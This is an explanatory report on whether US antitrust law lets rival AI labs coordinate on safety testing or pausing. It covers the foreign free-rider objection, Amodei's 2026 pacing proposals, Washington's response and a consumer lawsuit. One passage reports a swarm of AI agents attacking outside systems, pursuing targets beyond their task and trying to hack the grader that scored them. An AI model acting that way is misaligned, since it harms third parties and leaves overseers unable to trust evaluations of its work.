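# Antitrust Relief for AI Safety Agreements and the Foreign Free-Rider Objection

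## What are AI safety agreements between rivals, and what is the foreign free-rider objection?

An AI safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI developers about how they test their models, when a model is too dangerous to release, when they release models, or how fast they develop them. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Firms that join an agreement are signatories, and competitors that stay out are outsiders.

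American antitrust law protects competition, so agreements between competitors draw legal scrutiny. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) gave an early account of how cooperation between AI companies can make their systems safer but would also weaken the rivalry that competition law protects. In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A common argument against the exemption, called the foreign free-rider objection, is that if American companies hold back, foreign companies, above all Chinese ones, will take their customers or their technical lead. Free-riding means gaining from other people's restraint without sharing the burden.

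### Why a lab may cut safety work it would rather keep

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three authors were at OpenAI, explains why AI companies might want such agreements. Safety work takes time and staff that a company could use to release its product sooner. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they may not pay more for a safer one. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its testing improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

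Their paper models the problem as a game between two firms, with letters for the payoffs. The numbers here are only illustrative. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A cuts testing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B tests fully, Firm A gets 3 by also testing fully and 4 by cutting testing and shipping first. If Firm B cuts testing, Firm A gets 0 by testing fully, because its customers leave, and 1 by cutting too. Firm A does better by cutting in both cases, and Firm B faces the same choice, so both firms end up with 1 when both could have had 3.

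Trust alone doesn't give Firm A a reason to test. If *p* is Firm A's estimate of the probability that Firm B will test fully, testing is worth 3*p* to Firm A, and cutting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always more. If an inspector or a penalty reduces the payoff for being the only firm that cuts from 4 to 2, cutting is worth *p* + 1, and Firm A does better to test whenever *p* is above one half. An agreement that works therefore has to reduce the reward for cheating and give each firm grounds to believe that the other will comply.

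Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a large loss when nobody does, a small reward for cheating, and low exposure. Exposure is their term for the loss a firm suffers when it is careful and its rival is not (the 0 in the table). The foreign free-rider objection is essentially a claim about exposure to a careless rival outside the agreement.

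The model assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which the paper concedes may not hold in AI. Late entrants sometimes do better, partly because they can use the leader's research for free. The paper also asks why drug companies, which care a great deal about speed, don't race to the bottom in the same way. Its most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive in older industries.

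There is some evidence that AI labs feel the pressure the table describes. An OpenAI safety researcher who resigned in 2024 wrote that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces others who can cut corners to catch up (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" (*For once, Big Tech agreed on something*, 2026). In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the fact that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

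A price war has the same structure as the table, and the firms in it would like to agree to end it. The law forbids them to because their customers benefit from the war. Askell and colleagues argue that safety is different because some of the harm from careless development falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. They add that firms can stop competing to spend less on safety and still compete in research. This is true of an agreement about testing, but much less so of an agreement about how fast research may go.

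### Three kinds of agreement

**Joint testing and information sharing** requires the least from signatories. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation, limited to models already released to the public. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suspects that fear of regulators may explain the limit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also sharing signs of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

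**Common safety thresholds** go further. The signatories agree on the same limit, such as a score on a bioweapons knowledge test above which none of them releases a model without extra safeguards. The nearest real example is the accord on "super intelligence" that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord is only a partial example because it concerns how companies check themselves and sets no capability level at which they must stop.

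**Pacing agreements** delay or limit training, research or release. The most developed design is the "coordinated pausing" scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. As Felstead describes it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a looser version, in which companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training halts.

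The three kinds overlap. A threshold with a real consequence becomes a pause as soon as someone's model crosses it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives a longer list, including pooled computing power and jointly built test models, but most of its entries belong with the first kind.

### The antitrust vocabulary

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification. This per se rule can also cover agreements to restrict output, which a joint pause resembles. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. It is doubtful that greater safety counts as such a benefit.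 State attorneys general and private parties can sue as well as the federal government, and private parties may collect treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI. They built the complaint from the companies' own public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

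Relief from these rules varies in strength. An antitrust exemption is a statute that takes defined conduct outside the antitrust laws. A safe harbor is narrower and often weaker. It states conditions under which enforcers or courts will not treat conduct as a violation. The two federal enforcers, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, included safe harbors called "safety zones" in their 2000 guidelines on competitor collaborations, but withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Agency guidance generally only explains how the enforcers read the law and plan to use their discretion.

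Cybersecurity shows why the difference between guidance and an exemption matters. Companies were reluctant to warn their competitors about hackers, so in 2014 the two agencies issued guidance that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. The guidance could not protect a company from private lawsuits or state-law claims, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out, and enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Antitrust specialists generally don't want to repeat that step for AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them for its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and the most common answer was guidance without an exemption. One respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

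### The objection, premise by premise

In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. Both remarks appear, credited to Reuters, in a Chinese newspaper article by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Spelled out as an argument against antitrust relief, the worry needs four premises:

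1. Foreign developers will not be bound by the agreement.
2. Those outsiders compete with the signatories for customers, or can catch up with them in capability.
3. The terms of the agreement cost the signatories something that outsiders can take.
4. That loss outweighs the safety gained.

The first premise looks the safest. An American exemption would allow American firms to make agreements with one another but would impose no duty on a developer in China. Amodei makes coordination with authoritarian governments a separate step in his plan and admits that it would be hard to verify. But American firms can be outsiders too. SpaceXAI, for example, is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

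The second premise contains two alternative claims, which need different evidence. The first concerns sales. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that many of the top Chinese models are cheaper than Western ones or free to run (FDD 2026). The second concerns the capability lead, the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of another's. According to Just Security, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut this lead to between 4 and 6 months. A Chinese lab could close that gap without winning any American customers, or take customers with a cheap model that is still months behind.

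Whether the third premise holds depends on which terms the signatories accept. If two labs run the same safety test on models that are already public, a competitor in China does not obviously gain anything. But if they stop training for six months, they could lose their whole lead, based on Meserole's figures.

The fourth premise is a comparison in which safety counts on both sides. Anthropic warned in a 2026 essay, quoted by Felstead, that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". So even someone who cares only about safety, and not about American profits, could make the objection.

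### The reply that the race is mostly American

The main reply is directed at the second premise, chiefly its claim about customers. According to this reply, the commercial race is mostly among American firms. A lab that delays a model mainly fears losing customers to another American lab, which would be bound by the same agreement. In the payoff table, this means that Firm B, the rival that poses the danger, has also signed. Outsiders could still make up some share of the signatories' cut in output, which is called leakage, but this share should be small if the reply is right.

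People with different politics describe the race this way. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, spoke in March 2026 of "at least five frontier AI labs" that overtake one another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He meant it as praise, and as a reason for antitrust enforcers to hold back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money and expects the worst from it. Neither estimates how many customers would switch to a Chinese model if the American ones stopped improving for a while, and the reply works only if that number is low.

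Even if it is low, the half of the premise about catching up still holds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two positions are compatible because American rivals may push a lab to hurry while China remains the reason it gives for not slowing down.

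## Why did American AI companies ask for antitrust relief in 2026, and what answer did they get?

In January 2026, Amodei himself held a version of the foreign free-rider objection. He already described AI as an existential risk, but he thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September 12 he had changed his mind, and in an essay published that day he called for a slowdown and asked Washington to let competing labs discuss one. The heads of the other leading labs backed him the same day. The Trump administration and two prominent Senate Republicans were hostile to the antitrust part of the plan, and the accord the White House reached with the companies at the end of the month was about self-policing.

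### Earlier requests

Anthropic had first asked for much less. In a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination current antitrust law permits.

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic was interested in slowing down, but its conditions included that less cautious developers not use the time to catch up and that the terms be precise. The company wrote, in a passage quoted by the legal affairs site Lawfare, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". This precision creates a legal problem, because the more exactly competitors settle when they will and won't bring products to market, the more their agreement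 resembles an output restriction, which may fall under the per se rule. A vague pause would be safer in court, but no lab could tell whether the others were keeping to it.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, the signers argued that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

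The employees asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not for a slowdown to start or for an exemption. They signed as individuals, so the petition didn't commit any company to anything. But their reasoning already included foreign competition, since they said that neither companies nor countries can slow down alone.

### The September 12 essay

Amodei gave two reasons for going further. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance.

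Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

He also explained why he now favored a slowdown but thought one made little sense in 2023, when the idea of a pause first circulated. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so a lab that stopped would have had little to study. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He wrote that the risk could fall greatly if a slowdown gave labs even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and if labs used that time for alignment work (making models behave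 as intended).

Amodei's plan has three steps, though he did not insist on taking them strictly in order. The first is **embedded evaluators**, in which each frontier developer gives outside testers, such as the evaluation group METR, roughly the same access as an employee. The testers check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version gives the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a later agreement, the evaluators would also help each lab judge whether its rivals were complying.

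The next step, and the one that needs antitrust relief, is **coordination among companies in democratic countries** on standards and pace. Amodei called some forms of it "legally challenging" and said they would require government support.

The last step is **global coordination**, in which democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the levels of agreement Amodei had in mind. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives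 up little strategic advantage, and he compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

### How much relief, and how much time

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety conversations without breaking antitrust law. Constantin paraphrases him as saying that governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. Stan adds that Amodei thought government mediation would help.

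It's hard to say how narrow this was. Permission to talk is narrower than permission to agree on limits, and the plan calls for limits. Law360 described the exemption that AI companies sought as broad. The word "waiver" also doesn't specify who would grant it. If the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised not to sue, private lawsuits would still be possible, as they were under the 2014 cybersecurity guidance. Only an act of Congress could rule them out.

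Even an act of Congress would not cover Europe, where the American labs also do business and where nobody had asked for antitrust relief. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that since then its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors has covered sustainability.

Amodei conceded much of the free-rider objection about China. He wrote that pacing within democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow down by more than that lead, he warned, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" and create a serious national security risk. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes both passages.

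So in Amodei's view, labs in democratic countries can use the American lead to work on safety, but once it is gone they have to speed up again or bring China in. This is how he can support a slowdown that he considered impossible in January. But if Meserole's estimate of a lead of 4 to 6 months is right, companies in democracies could not get the extra year Amodei hoped for just by agreeing among themselves. They would also need China to slow down, or some way to lengthen the lead.

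### The other labs reply

The essay went up at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. By Berkowitz's timeline, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" about an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

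Agreement of this sort commits a company to little. Altman did also commit to giving evaluators the same employee-like access, but a lab can do that without anyone's permission. The chief executives had not settled what "slow" meant, and they had reasons other than safety to speak up. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

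Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the work began before Amodei publicly asked for permission to coordinate.

This weakened the case for relief, at least politically, because it raised the question of why labs that could already work together needed an exemption. Much depends on what they were working on, because shared testing carries far less legal risk than a joint limit on the pace of research. Altman's remark, as the Associated Press reported it, was about addressing AI safety in general, and he also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. The consumers who sued on September 18 cited the sequence of statements as evidence that the companies knew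 the antitrust risk and went ahead anyway.

### Washington's answer

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, gave the first reply from Trump's circle late on the day of the essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to the industry's advantage.

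Sacks was right that a company needs no exemption to slow down by itself, since Section 1 applies to agreements. But a lab that slows down alone is like Firm A when it tests fully and Firm B does not, and the labs wanted an agreement to avoid that. Sacks also argued, along with others that day, that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. That is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because a voluntary slowdown by the leading American labs would give China the same opening as an agreed one.

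On September 15 the chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called this the first public sign of how the administration saw the idea. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and he said that he was giving a personal opinion and that Trump would set AI policy. But he runs one of the two agencies that would have to write any guidance or decline to bring a case.

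Two Republican senators were blunter the same day at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the FBI director, according to a Politico report reprinted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of using talk of catastrophe to lock in a monopoly, and suggested that if they were about to destroy the world, they could simply stop. Josh Hawley said "Absolutely not" to an exemption because he would not let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude.

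The administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging", according to Law360. A moat here is a lasting barrier that protects an established company from competitors.

These objections have little to do with China. Ferguson, Cruz and Hawley distrusted the companies' motives and worried about market power at home, and they could hold the same view if no Chinese lab existed. The worry about China came from Sacks, Johnson and Bessent, and from a White House that the Associated Press described as not wanting to lose its edge. The same story lists pushback from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Answering the free-rider objection would therefore have removed only part of the resistance to an exemption.

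### The defense bill and the stalled talks

Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass every year, so it is useful for passing measures that might fail alone. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, were behind the idea, so it had some support in both parties.

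Congress had still enacted no exemption by September 18, as the consumers stressed in their complaint. The attempt does show that the idea predated Amodei's essay. But by the time the public heard about it, the essay had turned a provision in a long bill into a fight over whether the largest AI companies could be trusted.

Broader AI safety legislation also stalled that month. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November elections. The same day, Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

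### The White House Accord

Johnson was at the White House that day for the signing of the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

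Basu's account of the terms does not mention antitrust, and an accord with the president could not have created an exemption, because that takes a statute. The companies got official backing for outside evaluators, a part of Amodei's plan that each of them could already carry out alone. They got nothing for coordination among themselves, the only part that required antitrust relief. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step toward global coordination.

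Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord on television on October 4. She said self-regulation by big tech had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

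### From permission to legislation

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

His description of the middle step changed between the two essays. In September, companies in democratic countries were to coordinate with government support, whereas in November, democratic governments and industry were to "work together to govern the pace of AI". This matters for antitrust because if Congress limits the pace of AI development, each company can comply without making an agreement with its competitors, which removes much of the Section 1 problem. The free-rider objection remains, because neither an American statute nor a private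 agreement would bind a lab in Beijing.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continues during the delay. As an experiment, it also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic made these decisions alone, so it needed no antitrust exemption, and no other lab has to match them.

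## Which safety agreements does American antitrust law forbid now?

Anthropic could delay its own training run without an exemption because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If OpenAI promised to match the delay, a court would have to decide whether the two companies had an agreement. It would then ask whether the agreement was a naked limit on output, meaning one that does nothing except reduce what competitors supply. If not, the court would weigh its effects under the rule of reason. American courts do not appear to have ruled on an AI safety agreement yet. Judging by cases from other industries, a formal joint pause is probably illegal, joint testing of released models is probably legal, and the legality of much of what the labs want is less clear.

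### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 covers informal understandings as well as signed contracts. In criminal cases over price fixing, bid rigging and market division, the understanding is itself the offense, even if nobody acts on it, according to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes.

Competitors in a small industry watch one another and often do the same thing without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court ruled that the case could not go ahead, because each company might have had its own reasons to stay out. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behavior alone is not enough. Section 1 therefore doesn't stop Google from delaying a model because it has seen Anthropic delay one, but it does apply if Google delays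 because the two have promised each other to do so.

OpenAI's charter contains a promise close to the line between a company's own decision and an agreement with a competitor. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Felstead argues that a promise to stop competing could pass as OpenAI's own decision. A promise to assist is harder to defend, because the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing. The charter is so vague about when the promise takes effect that it may never do so.

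### Whether the agreement is a naked limit on output

The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had restricted how many football games its member universities could televise. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits between competitors under the per se rule, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition.

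A joint pause appears to fit that description, and under the per se rule the labs could not defend themselves by proving the model was dangerous.

The Court judged the NCAA's television plan under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule because football requires some agreements between competitors. Teams cannot play at all unless they agree on matters such as field size and the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because its plan raised prices and kept games off the air that viewers wanted to see.

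Felstead notes that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. This is a better argument for AI labs than the football one, since judges have no experience with AI pauses. The football argument depends on the product needing an agreement to exist, and labs have sold models for years without agreeing on a pace of development.

A pause might do better under antitrust law as part of a larger joint project. In 1985 Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation makes firms more productive by combining their efforts. Labs that jointly investigate a dangerous capability, and hold back the affected models only until they finish, could argue that the delay serves the research. A court would then ask why the research required all of them to stop selling.

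Labs that agree on prices or divide customers risk per se condemnation, whatever their reasons. Felstead imagines two labs that set a minimum price for their safest models so that safety research stays funded, and two others that divide the market, with one serving businesses and the other consumers.

### Whether safety counts as a defense

Under the rule of reason, the labs could offer a justification for their agreement, but it would have to concern competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety justification from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). In the Court's view,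 Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and a professional association could not reopen the question in court. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products because it thought doing so would amount to repealing the statute.

A lab that tells a judge that competition makes AI too dangerous is making the same argument the engineers made, but about a larger danger. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. On that reasoning, a court might look more favorably on a pause that a failed safety test triggers and outsiders monitor. But bad engineering also harms people outside the sale, such as those who drive over a badly built bridge. The only difference left is the size of the harm, and the 1978 ruling did not depend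 on that.

A narrower defense could work for labs that agree on a common safety test and publish the results. Those results would help customers compare the safety of different models, whereas the engineers' rule kept prices from customers. Better-informed customers benefit competition, and the rule of reason requires a benefit of that kind. This defense would not help labs that agree to pause.

Foreign competition also helps the labs in court. Under the rule of reason, a court asks how much power the signatories have over their market. The more easily American customers could switch to Chinese models during a pause, the less the pause would hurt them and the stronger the labs' defense would be. Easier switching would also mean more leakage. The labs' lawyers would therefore want to prove in court that Chinese models are close substitutes, while supporters of an exemption tell Congress that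 they are not.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, when one developer's model fails a safety test, every lab halts similar work and related publications. Felstead assesses the scheme's four versions, which differ in what makes the other developers stop.

In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing. When they hear that a rival's model has failed, each decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to stop. Without an agreement, a Section 1 claim would have little basis, but there is also little to keep a developer from continuing. Anthropic has written that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

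In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tests all their frontier models. Each promises to stop work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's has. The developers have no contract with one another, but a failed test at Google would halt work at OpenAI, so the arrangement can function as a joint limit on output.

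Courts call this structure a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which rivals coordinate through a common partner. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organizing one among e-book publishers. Felstead still finds a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement. If the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion, the labs can plausibly argue for the rule of reason. They would also find it harder to use the pause to protect their sales.

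A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest version. The developers sign a contract with one another to take each step of the scheme, and a third party runs the tests. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would hold the agreement illegal per se, because it is a written promise among competitors to reduce supply.

In the last version, a law requires the pause, so the developers need no agreement with one another.

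Felstead points out that in the private versions, the features that make a pause credible also help to prove an agreement. The commitment to pause is itself an agreement. Notices about failed tests show that rivals discussed what they would produce. Mutual inspections let a plaintiff argue that each company relied on the others to comply, and penalties suggest that the companies expected cheating. Price-fixing cartels need similar monitoring and penalties because each member gains by secretly selling more than its share. A judge who saw only those features could not easily tell a safety pact from a cartel.

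### Testing, information and thresholds

Other safety agreements carry less risk and are listed below in rough order of risk. The order is inferred from the older cases, and an agreement's details could raise or lower its rank.

| Agreement between rivals | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Test one another's released models | Low |
| Share incident reports and safety methods | Low, unless commercial plans come with them |
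| Test one another's unreleased models | Moderate |
| Use a common test, with each lab free to act on the result | Low to moderate |
| Hold back any model that crosses a common limit | High |
| Stop work when any signatory's model fails | Highest |

Labs that test one another's models do not promise to sell less. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason, including incident reports and jointly built test models. The legal risk is higher for unreleased models, because a rival that examines one learns what its owner is about to sell and may be able to guess when.

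The antitrust risk of exchanging information depends on what competitors share. Describing a security failure, or a method for catching deceptive behavior, reveals little about a company's commercial plans. But competitors who know one another's release dates, prices and product strategy can compete less hard without making a formal agreement.

A common threshold is fairly safe legally if it is only a measurement. Labs could agree on how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons and then each decide what to do about the score. If they agree not to release models above a certain score, they have limited output, at least for those models.

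Even agreements to modest delays raise an antitrust problem. Just Security describes an executive order that asked developers to allow a voluntary 30-day government review before releasing new frontier models. Several companies might be willing to give the government longer, but not if their rivals give only 30 days. If the companies agreed with each other on a longer period, they would be agreeing to delay their products.

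The same article considers an agreement to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, to slow Chinese labs' efforts to distill them. All the leading companies would have to take part, because access to one comparable model could be enough for a copy. But the leading competitors would then be jointly withholding their best products from most customers, which may be a per se violation. The law therefore obstructs an agreement meant to protect the American lead over China.

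### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic*, a consumer lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, raises some of these questions in a federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

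The plaintiffs argue that the companies formed a contract through their public statements. They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other executives accepted it by endorsing it the same day. They describe the pact as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan points out that the complaint includes no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

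The companies can reply that approving of a proposal is not a promise to follow it. Musk's "Dario is right", for example, does not commit SpaceXAI to delay anything. Praising a proposal and then doing as one likes is close to the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

But the plaintiffs have more than a set of similar statements, because OpenAI has confirmed several weeks of joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their case would be much stronger if that work turned out to cover pace as well as testing. OpenAI did not name SpaceXAI as a participant, so the case against that company looks weaker.

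According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It doesn't have to, because under the engineers' case a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defense. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI could kill everyone, but he objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies. Huamani adds that the plaintiffs do not mind if the companies ask Congress or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But the plaintiffs also use Amodei's public request for a waiver against the companies, so others may conclude that it is safer not to raise the question in public.

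The plaintiffs will find it hard to prove harm. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less than they would be under full competition. To put a figure on the loss, they would have to show how good the models would have become without the alleged pact. They also sued six days after the essay, probably too early to see any effect on the products.

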